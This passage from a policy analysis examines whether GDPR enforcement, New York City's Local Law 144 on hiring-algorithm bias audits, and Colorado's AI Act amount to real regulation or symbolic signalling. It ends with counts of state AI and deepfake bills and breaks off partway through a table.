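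Limited capacity accounts for part of the delay. In 2013 the Irish authority had about 30 staff and an office in the small town of Portarlington. It now has more than 200 staff, but its 2024 budget was under €30 million, roughly what Meta takes in every two hours. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases, 45 per cent more than the year before, and finished 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* reports that the authority also concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority, up 43 per cent, and four large inquiries. The authority has grown, as defenders of modest first laws would hope, but its caseload has grown faster.

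### Deadlines and a retreat

In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cases. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or up to 27 in complex cases. All nine Irish cases took longer than 15 months from start to finish, and seven took longer than 27, although those times also include the stages after the draft. The new deadlines do not apply to appeals in national courts, which are holding up payment of the fines.

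That same November the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR itself, which The Verge's *America desperately needs new privacy laws* (2026) calls a rollback. Among other changes, the proposal would narrow the definition of personal data and relax the GDPR's version of California's breach rule. Organisations must now report most breaches to their authority within 72 hours. Under the proposal, they would have to report only breaches that pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do it. DLA Piper's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026) found that reported breaches rose 22 per cent in a year, though such counts can't show whether breaches became more common or organisations reported them more honestly.

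Within a few weeks, the EU decided to enforce the GDPR faster and proposed to demand less of companies. The enforcement deadlines suggest that the GDPR is more than symbolic, because a regulation on administrative procedure brings lawmakers little publicity. The proposed loosening reflects worries about European competitiveness that have little to do with whether the GDPR worked.

### What changed on websites

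The GDPR did change what companies do, though partly in ways lawmakers did not intend. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar services, many of which collect visitors' data. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer such suppliers for visitors from the EU. They mostly dropped small suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 both changes had largely disappeared, except among advertising companies, which regulators watched most closely.

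That pattern resembles the early compliance that defenders of signalling laws describe. Companies prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed after seeing little of it in the first months, but stayed careful where they still expected scrutiny.

Other changes lasted longer. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps were presumably careless with data, which the law was meant to prevent, but users also lost apps they might have liked.

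The GDPR looks most like an empty ritual in consent banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. An older EU law requires consent for cookies, and the GDPR raised the standard that consent must meet. The computer scientist Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the most common banner systems on popular British websites in 2020 and found that only 11.8 per cent met minimal legal requirements. In a small experiment, removing the reject button from a banner's first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. Ash Johnson cites an estimate that the banners cost the EU $2.3 billion a year in compliance and lost time, and says most users click through them unread. Millions of websites display the banners, but many visitors have no more control over their data than before.

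### Copying the GDPR

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that the GDPR's language of fundamental rights is "rhetorical cover" for managing risk and keeping institutions stable, and that other democracies should not copy European rules because of that language. They may be right about the language, but a law with a misleading preamble can still work. Newig's test depends on what lawmakers could expect a law's provisions to achieve, and lawmakers who authorised fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue very likely expected them to have some effect.

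The GDPR's drafters could have expected trouble from the one-stop shop, since they knew where the technology companies had their offices and how small the Irish authority was. The European Data Protection Board's power to overrule a lead authority suggests they saw the danger and included a partial remedy. On this evidence, the GDPR is a demanding law with a serious fault in its enforcement, and it is wrong to call it symbolic.

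The GDPR has also influenced data protection laws in many countries outside Europe. The EU encourages this through the size of its market and by letting personal data flow freely to countries whose protections the European Commission judges adequate. Japan added safeguards for Europeans' data to win that status in 2019. The legal scholar Paul Schwartz, whom Mei and Sag cite, therefore gives such dealings with individual countries more weight than Bradford does in explaining how EU rules spread.

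Brazil's legislature passed its own version of the GDPR in July 2018, less than two months after the European law took effect. France imposed the first large GDPR fine, €50 million on Google, six months later, so Brazil copied the European text before anyone knew how well regulators would enforce it.

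## New York City's law on AI hiring tools

In November 2021, the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which regulates software that screens job applicants. It was the first law anywhere to make employers publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, which are independent checks on whether a program favours some groups of people over others. City politicians still value having been first. *Artificially Inevitable*, a September 2026 report from the city's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, introduced the law as "first-in-the-nation".

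The council tried for years, with little success, to make the city's own algorithms more transparent before it turned to private employers. Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the hiring bill in early 2020. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, so it became law in December 2021, three weeks before he left office. He presumably did not want credit for the first law of its kind.

### Three duties and a ratio

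The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. This notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

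The main number in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 men and 42 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84 for women. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and may lead to an investigation. If only 39 women had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.78.

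Some tools give each applicant a score instead, and the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median. The first draft of the city's rules compared average scores, but the city changed this after public comments. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither version detects bias reliably, because neither covers the whole range of scores. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scorers are all men. The published ratio is 1, meaning the two groups' rates are equal, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which sells these audits and had to use the measure they criticised.

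Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under it, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law therefore imposes transparency duties, which cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability. News coverage gave a different impression. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes a summer 2023 report that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

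### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement and leaves the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The Department published a first draft of the rules in September 2022 and a second that December, and held a hearing on each, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The starting date moved from January 2023 to April and then to 5 July.

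Under the final rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. If a hospital ranks nurses by a total that is 40 per cent software score, 30 per cent interview and 30 per cent references, the law applies. If it changes the weights to 30 for the software and 40 for the interview, the law no longer applies, although the program is the same and may be just as biased. The tool must also be one in which a computer sets at least some of the internal weights, so a formula written by hand to favour men would fall outside the law.

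Each employer makes this judgement for itself, and a job applicant has no formal way to challenge it. The city put the duties on employers because it has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Employers are therefore responsible for auditing programs that they usually rent and cannot inspect. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also covered developers.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

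In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents that the law requires (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to half an hour on each, searching its website and job listings as an applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

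About 95 per cent of the employers had no published report, but Wright and colleagues do not conclude that all of them were breaking the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the rules. It might still be looking for an auditor. It might have received a bad audit and hidden it, or posted a good one where nobody can find it. It might also have emailed its notices to applicants, which is legal, and the students would not have seen them because they did not apply for jobs. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody can treat a missing document as a breach without knowing whether the law covers the employer.

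Wright and colleagues also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, the study's most direct sign that the law changed anyone's behaviour. That may not have helped applicants, because the people who replaced the software may be more biased. The researchers conclude that nobody can know whether the law has reduced discrimination, because there is no count of covered employers and no central register of audits.

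### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one kind of job. Only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had published an audit. The law requires a new audit every year, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

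Fifty-three per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among 386. These findings can both be true because each audit contains many ratios, for each sex, each racial group and combinations of the two, and a single low one is enough to put an audit in the 53 per cent. The larger collection also covers an extra year.

Missing data is a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Suppose the earlier example had another 20 applicants who did not state their sex, all of them women. If the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 120, or 0.35, and their ratio would be 0.70 instead of 0.84. If the software advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.03. Gerchick and colleagues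 did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this is an extreme case. If the people who didn't answer resembled those who did, the figure falls to 28 per cent.

Employers without enough records of their own may use test data. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their audits could not show how the tool treats real people. Some employers posted results that pooled data from many companies, so readers could not tell how much came from the employer itself.

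Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) found some of the reasons for this poor quality when they interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners for *Auditing Work*. The auditors needed data that software vendors held, but the law did not require vendors to provide it. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Other audits inferred race and sex from names, which the rules prohibit. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor was. Some advised clients on improving their tools, while others thought that anyone who did so was no longer independent.

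A few of them still saw some good in the law. One said that the audits made clients think for the first time about how their software worked, and led staff outside the technical departments to ask questions about it. Another compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

### An employer's choice in numbers

Auditors also told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Withholding the results can be rational for an employer whose audit finds, for example, a ratio of 0.70. Publishing them would comply with Local Law 144 but give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, and no law protects the employer from being sued over what it discloses. Not publishing risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500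 over a year.

The rest of the numbers are invented. Suppose a lawsuit costs the employer $2 million, and publishing the bad audit raises the chance of one by 10 percentage points. Publishing a good audit, with a ratio of 0.95, raises it by half a percentage point. The city catches and fines 2 per cent of employers that fail to publish a required audit.

| Audit result | Expected cost of publishing | Expected cost of silence |
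|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 0.70 | 10% × $2 million = $200,000 | 2% × $547,500 = $10,950 |
| Ratio of 0.95 | 0.5% × $2 million = $10,000 | 2% × $547,500 = $10,950 |

Only the employer with the good audit publishes it, and that decision is close. The public then sees mostly favourable audits, as Wright and colleagues found. They also found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began, though they do not know why.

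The employer with the bad audit would publish it only if the city caught at least about 37 per cent of employers that publish nothing. That figure depends heavily on what a lawsuit costs. The first federal case over a hiring algorithm, which involved software that rejected older applicants, settled in 2023 for $365,000. If a lawsuit cost that much, the city would need to catch only about 7 per cent. Hiding an audit is also risky because applicants who sue for some other reason may obtain it in court, where it would look worse than if the employer had published it.

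The law leaves unclear whether violations are counted per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant. If they are counted per applicant and ten people apply each day, the maximum fine rises to almost $5.5 million a year. The city would then need to catch fewer than 4 per cent of silent employers, even if a lawsuit costs $2 million. The city could have settled this at no cost by adding a sentence to the rules.

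An employer can also avoid the choice by not ordering an audit, so that it never learns the ratio. Or, like the hospital, it can give the software slightly less weight than the interview, which is legal and costs nothing.

### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the Department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the review found the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the Department. In one call, according to Timko and Schmidt's blog post *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the operator advised the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. They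 wrote the post for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of the bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

The Department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. The Department had not used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

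The choice of those 32 companies matters even more than the missed violations. They came from lists of companies with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had made. The Department therefore inspected no employers that had failed to publish an audit, so the 2 per cent chance of detection in the example is probably too high.

Otherwise the Department relied on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time told the council that it had not received many. Applicants are poorly placed to complain because they rarely know that software rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score. California's breach law can work even when companies hide breaches, because stolen data tends to turn up elsewhere, but nothing similar exposes a biased hiring tool.

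Sources disagree about whether the Department could have investigated without complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows such enforcement and that the Department rarely used it. The Department said it was short of resources and had seen no evidence of widespread violations, but the way it had looked for violations makes that weak evidence that they were rare.

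### What the city has done since

The Department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, proper records, advice from the technology office and checks on whether companies renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violators nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had found. The reforms should help the Department handle complaints better, but the silent employer in the example is still almost as safe from enforcement as before.

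A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the Department. It has since become much more aggressive in its enforcement. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), the law firm's April briefing for clients, lists hidden fees, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, underpaid delivery workers and employment agencies that charge illegal fees, but not Local Law 144. In February the Department warned 56,000 employers about the city's law on time off work, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Announces Major Expansion of Protected Time Off* (2026). So the Department can contact employers without waiting for complaints, although it makes sense to put the time-off law first, since that law covers 4.3 million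 workers.

The hiring law may still benefit from the change. In a speech in autumn 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, 2026). Days later the council held a hearing with the leading AI companies, at which a former AI researcher warned of human extinction. The 2021 law once put the council at the frontier of AI regulation, and *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (McDonough, 2026) describes a council that wants to position itself there.

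### Why the law is weak

Lobbying explains much of the law's narrow scope, though not the helpline's misdirected calls. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments in the last round of rule-making, in January 2023. Software vendors and hiring platforms called the rules too broad and burdensome, and vendors asked for narrower definitions and more control over the audits. Civil society groups asked the Department to drop the "substantially assist" criterion because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt, but the Department kept it. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law also said that vendors and large employers had weakened the definition. Labour unions, whose members the law might have helped, hardly took part.

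The Department's small capacity explains some of the rest. Mayuga testified that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the de Blasio administration had given it no new resources for the law. Blaming the previous mayor was convenient for Mayuga, who served under his successor, Eric Adams. By then the city had adopted three annual budgets under Adams, and the Department was still citing a lack of resources months later. Even so, answering the phone properly and using an existing workbook would have cost very little. The council could also have given the job to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces its other laws against discrimination and knows the subject.

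The method was untested too. There were no agreed standards for auditing hiring software in 2021, and Mayuga called the bias audit a "novel and, at the time, undefined concept". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that even the final rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The first law of its kind could be expected to use a flawed measure of bias, and the Department did try to improve it between drafts. But a public register of audits or a list of employers that use such tools requires no new science.

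These three causes explain most of the law's weaknesses without assuming that the council wanted to signal action. The mayor's refusal to sign and the two rounds of hearings also suggest that the law was not an empty gesture. The council may have believed that publicity would shame employers into buying fairer software. But it should have been less confident about letting employers decide for themselves whether the law applied, because that problem was foreseeable and civil society groups explained it before the rules were final.

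The city's handling of the law after it was drafted looks more like signalling. Wright and colleagues published their findings in 2024, but DLA Piper was still describing the same definition in January 2026. After state auditors showed the Department its failures, it refused the reforms most likely to uncover employers that were hiding. Officials kept citing the law as the first of its kind. Credit claiming explains this neglect better than it explains the original drafting, because by then everyone involved could see which parts did not work.

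## Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before any company had to obey it. The law, Senate Bill 24-205, is widely called the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. New York City had regulated one use of AI and mostly asked employers to publish figures, but Colorado made companies responsible for preventing discrimination by "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and government services.

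### Reasonable care

The act mainly required developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them to make decisions about people, to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term meant unlawful discrimination that results from using an AI system, whether or not anybody intended it. Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume a developer had used reasonable care if it followed the steps listed in the act, unless the state showed otherwise.

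Colorado's AI Act covered, for example, software that landlords use to score prospective tenants. The developer had to tell the landlord what data had gone into the software and what risks it knew of. The landlord had to adopt a risk-management policy, assess the software's impact, review it every year for discrimination and publish a statement about the high-risk systems it used. The landlord also had to tell applicants about the software and let rejected applicants correct wrong data and appeal, to a human if possible. If the software rejected far more Black applicants than white ones and the landlord had never checked for discrimination, the state could act even if no applicant had noticed the pattern.

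Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so a rejected tenant could not sue under it. Companies did not have to give the attorney general their impact assessments unless asked. On the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's podcast *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), the lawyer David Stauss recalled a suggestion that companies file every assessment with the state. He said the drafters dropped it because the state would have had to pay for storage and for people to read the filings. The attorney general therefore needed some reason to suspect a company before asking for its assessments, although developers and deployers had to report any discrimination they discovered.

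### First, with reservations

Colorado's AI Act was the first of its kind partly because a similar bill in Connecticut died after the governor, who did not want his state to go first, threatened a veto. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, borrowed heavily from that bill by the Connecticut senator James Maroney, who had shared his template with colleagues in several states, according to Pluribus News' *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026*. Colorado's bill passed on 8 May 2024, the last day of the session.

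Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill originated in "model legislation written by an HR tech company". The company, Workday, said it had talked to lawmakers in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado, though it did congratulate the governor. The origin Scherer described resembles the spread of Virginia's privacy law, but much of the technology industry fought the Colorado bill, both before and after it passed.

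Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May with a letter criticising it. He wrote that he was signing "with reservations" and was "concerned about the impact this law may have on an industry" that was driving technology in the state. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he wanted companies and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect. Earlier that month he had told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because its duties would not begin until February 2026, which left time for improvements. The delay let Polis sign the law while siding with its critics.

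The sponsors had fewer doubts, at least in public. Their press release, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), calls the law the most far-reaching AI legislation in the country. In it, Rodriguez says Colorado is "setting an example for the rest of the country to follow", and Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce the law, speaks of "national leadership". But a week after the signing, Rodriguez had already promised to "get this right". In January 2026 he recalled his surprise that Polis had signed a first-in-the-nation law, and said it remained to be seen whether that was "a gift or a curse". When Polis signed the replacement, Rodriguez told reporters, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

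### Two years of changes

Rodriguez first tried to amend the act in the spring of 2025, after a task force had studied it, and failed. At a special session that August he tried, in his words, to "gut the bill down to just pure disclosures", with a right to correct wrong data. That also failed, and legislators could agree only to delay the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor, says in a press article reproduced by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2025) that one major sticking point was which automated systems the law should cover.

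Polis then hired a facilitator, who brought technology companies, venture capitalists, schools, health care providers and others together every week. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* says the next bill contained many of the group's recommendations.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 act. On 27 April a federal court ordered Weiser not to enforce it, or any law amending it, until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled on xAI's case. Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 four days later. It passed within nine days with sponsors from both parties, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law repealed the 2024 act and set a third starting date, 1 January 2027.

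Rodriguez had offered to drop the duty of care and the risk assessments eight months before xAI sued, so the lawsuit was probably not the main reason for the repeal. The old act was due to take effect on 30 June, so legislators had to change it that spring if they wanted to do so before it started. The lawsuit may have hurried them, and the federal government was also pressing states to hold back on AI laws.

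### What went and what stayed

The new act regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision in a covered field. The table compares the new act with the one it replaced.

| Item | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessments, risk-management policy, annual reviews | Deployers | Dropped |
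| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Technical information for deployers | Developers | Kept |
| Notice that a system is in use | Deployers | Kept |
| Explanation, correction of data and appeal after a bad outcome | Deployers, with human review if possible | Kept, with an explanation within 30 days and "meaningful human review" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $20,000 per violation | Kept |
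| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that found and fixed it | Until 2030, 60 days to fix it after a warning, unless the violation was knowing or repeated |
| Detailed rules | Attorney general may write them | Attorney general must write them by 1 January 2027 |
| Contracts that make someone else pay for one's own discrimination | No rule | Added: such clauses are void |
| Yearly report to the legislature on enforcement | None | Added, from January 2028 |

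Discrimination is still illegal in Colorado, and the new act makes clear that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination law. But the landlord no longer has to check whether the software treats groups differently. Each rejected applicant learns that software played a part and can ask a person to look again. This review will catch a mistaken eviction record but rarely a bias against Black applicants, which nobody can see in a single rejection and which the impact assessment might have found. Colorado has moved from the risk regulation that Kaminski describes, which tries to reduce harm in advance, towards remedies for individuals afterwards.

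The new act reaches further in a few respects. Polis had noted that the old act contained exceptions for small deployers, whereas the new one applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). However, lenders, schools and insurers that already follow certain other laws count as complying with the new act's disclosure duties.

### Rules without enforcement

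Attorney General Weiser's office published a revised draft of the rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Final rules were due by 1 January, and the US Chamber of Commerce expected them only shortly before that date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says the Chamber wanted at least a year between the final rules and the duties taking effect. The attorney general's office offered instead to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this promise would not bind a later attorney general, which is a fair point, since Weiser's last term ends in January 2027. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules at the October hearing.

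Much will depend on how the rules treat the phrase "materially influence". The statute covers software if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the result. The New York hospital that avoided the hiring law by cutting the software's weight from 40 to 30 per cent could not avoid Colorado's so easily. The Chamber is asking for a narrower presumption about when software has such influence. If Weiser or his successor agrees, Colorado could end up with the same problem as New York, where employers exempt themselves from the law.

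The court's order also blocks enforcement of the new act, and that block was still in place in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Finishing the rules will not be enough to lift the order, because the court must also decide xAI's case. Unless it decides the case before 1 January, companies will have new duties from that date, but the attorney general will be unable to penalise them for ignoring them.

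### Two-fifths of a lawyer

Nonpartisan staff at the Colorado legislature write fiscal notes estimating what each bill will cost the state. These notes show what each version of the act gave the attorney general, whose office is the Department of Law.

| Version | Attorney general | Other state bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | Nothing | Nothing |
| Disclosure bill as drafted in August 2025, not passed in that form | Nothing | $4.78 million and 26.6 staff |
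| Delay passed in August 2025 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2026 act | $46,190 and 0.4 staff, for one year | Nothing |

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) projected that the attorney general would handle complaints and developers' reports "within existing appropriations", alongside complaints about roofers and car dealers. A state official later told reporters that legislators do not usually set money aside for a law that starts two budget years later (Denver7, *Colorado's artificial intelligence law faces uncertain future*). That is a reasonable defence of the 2024 figure, but it doesn't explain the 2026 figure, because the 2026 act starts within the budget year.

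The $46,190 pays for part of one lawyer's time to write the rules. For the following year, the analysts projected no spending and no staff. They had first estimated $100,403 and 0.8 staff, but cut this two days later. JBC Staff (2026), who advise the legislature's Joint Budget Committee, attribute the cut to new information from the Department of Law. Weiser's own department evidently thought it could manage with less and planned to treat AI complaints like any others, so legislators do not appear to have refused him the money.

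The large costs in these documents come from the state's own use of AI. In JBC Staff's (2025) costing of the August 2025 bill, two-thirds of the money would have gone to the governor's office and the rest to the courts and two departments, with none for policing companies. Nobody had planned for these costs. In 2024 the analysts assumed that the act would not affect existing state computer systems, but software makers then built generative AI into ordinary office products. The courts, which had warned from the start that the act might cover their probation work, asked for seven staff and were given half a position. The information technology office estimated that it would need $5.4 million a year and 33 staff even under a narrower rival bill, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009* (2025).

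Budget forecasters meanwhile expected the state's reserve to fall roughly $700 million short of its legally required level. Because the state was one of the larger organisations that would have had to comply with the act, legislators had a budgetary reason to postpone or shrink it, unrelated to publicity or the technology industry.

### Credit claimed or lessons learned

The suspicious reading is that Colorado took credit for the law and then withdrew its substance. Sponsors and the attorney general advertised a national first, and even the senators announcing the repeal called the 2024 act "first-of-its-kind". The governor signed it because its hardest requirements were nearly two years away. Nobody funded enforcement. The duty of care and the impact assessments, which had justified calling the law far-reaching, never took effect.

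A more charitable reading is that the legislature acted early, learned that people could not carry out the law, and narrowed it. The act's scope confused people. Rodriguez described a man who photographed medical equipment for a website and whose lawyer had told him the act covered him because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez also admitted that the drafters had consulted the big technology companies thoroughly but not the small firms. Most signalling laws are neglected, but the sponsors of this one spent two years on amendments, at least two of which failed. They would hardly have done that if they had only wanted publicity.

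The kinder reading is weakest in its claim that nobody could have carried out the act. Rodriguez said that some companies were ready for the February 2026 date and others weren't. Stauss noted that Colorado's privacy law already requires companies to write similar assessments of how they handle data. Large firms could probably have complied, and the legislature could have exempted small ones or clarified the definitions while keeping the assessments for everyone else. Instead, it dropped the assessments entirely, which was close to what industry had asked for.

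Lobbying therefore explains the repeal better than either reading does alone. Signalling explains Polis's actions best, since his letter let him take both sides. It explains the lack of enforcement funding fairly well and Rodriguez's actions poorly. Being first may have made the lobbying worse, because companies concentrated their efforts on the one state that could set a precedent.

### What 2027 could settle

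A lack of fines in 2027 will prove little. The court may still be considering xAI's case, and even if it rules quickly, a company that receives a warning can avoid a fine by fixing the problem within 60 days. The attorney general's first report, in January 2028, may omit such cases because the act requires the report to cover enforcement actions, and warnings come before those.

The budget for the year starting in July 2027 will be more informative. The legislature will decide it in the first months of 2027, and the fiscal note shows no enforcement staff for that year. If the court lifts its order and the attorney general still neither requests nor receives investigators, the view that the act signals action instead of reducing risk will become much more plausible. A fourth starting date would also support that view, unless a court imposed it.

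Regardless of xAI's case, researchers could also test the notices directly, as the Cornell students did in New York. They could apply for jobs and flats in Colorado, count how many organisations disclose their software, and see what happens when a rejected applicant asks for human review. If many reviews change the decision, the narrower law gives applicants protection that the old one only promised, but the right to appeal helps them little if reviewers almost always confirm the software's answer.

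The best test of the sponsors' motives is whether they follow their own plan. Rodriguez called the 2024 act a "chassis" on which Colorado would build rules for one industry after another, and he hoped to add more liability as the technology matured. Now that the general duty is gone, bills restoring testing for employers, landlords or lenders would support his account that the legislature started too broadly and learned from it. He expected chatbots to be the big subject of 2026, and Colorado passed a chatbot law that year. If the sponsors keep moving on to new subjects and nobody returns to hiring and housing, it will be hard to believe that preventing discrimination there was ever their main aim.

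## Deepfake laws and the mix of AI bills in US states

After Colorado passed its AI Act, legislators in other states introduced dozens of broad bills against algorithmic discrimination in 2025. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of them failed. That year, states passed 67 laws on deepfakes, which are pictures, video or sound that AI has made or altered to show something that never happened. Discrimination and fake sexual images are both familiar harms, so familiarity alone can't explain why deepfake bills pass and broad discrimination bills don't.

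### Counting AI bills

The fullest counts come from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for companies and other clients. Its *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. MultiState uses a broad definition that, according to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), covers study groups, budget items, self-driving cars, facial recognition and even laws that protect AI from regulation. About one in eight of the 2025 bills became law, which is close to normal, since MultiState puts the average for all state bills below 15 per cent. The failure of most AI bills is therefore weak evidence that their sponsors were only posing.

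Others count differently. Brennen and colleagues at New York University found 159 AI laws in 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked only 210 bills because it left out criminal law, task forces and anything else unlikely to create work for companies. For University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), students sorted a list from the National Conference of State Legislatures by theme. Oversight of the public sector came first with 223 bills, and biometrics and deepfakes together came fifth with 64. MultiState's count by summer 2025 was nearly the reverse, with 64 bills on government use and 301 on deepfakes. The Florida students probably filed many deepfake bills under child safety or labelling.

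The best overview for 2026 is *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), which counts 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, counted deepfake bills in March. The table combines these sources, so its rows are not strictly comparable.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026, to July |
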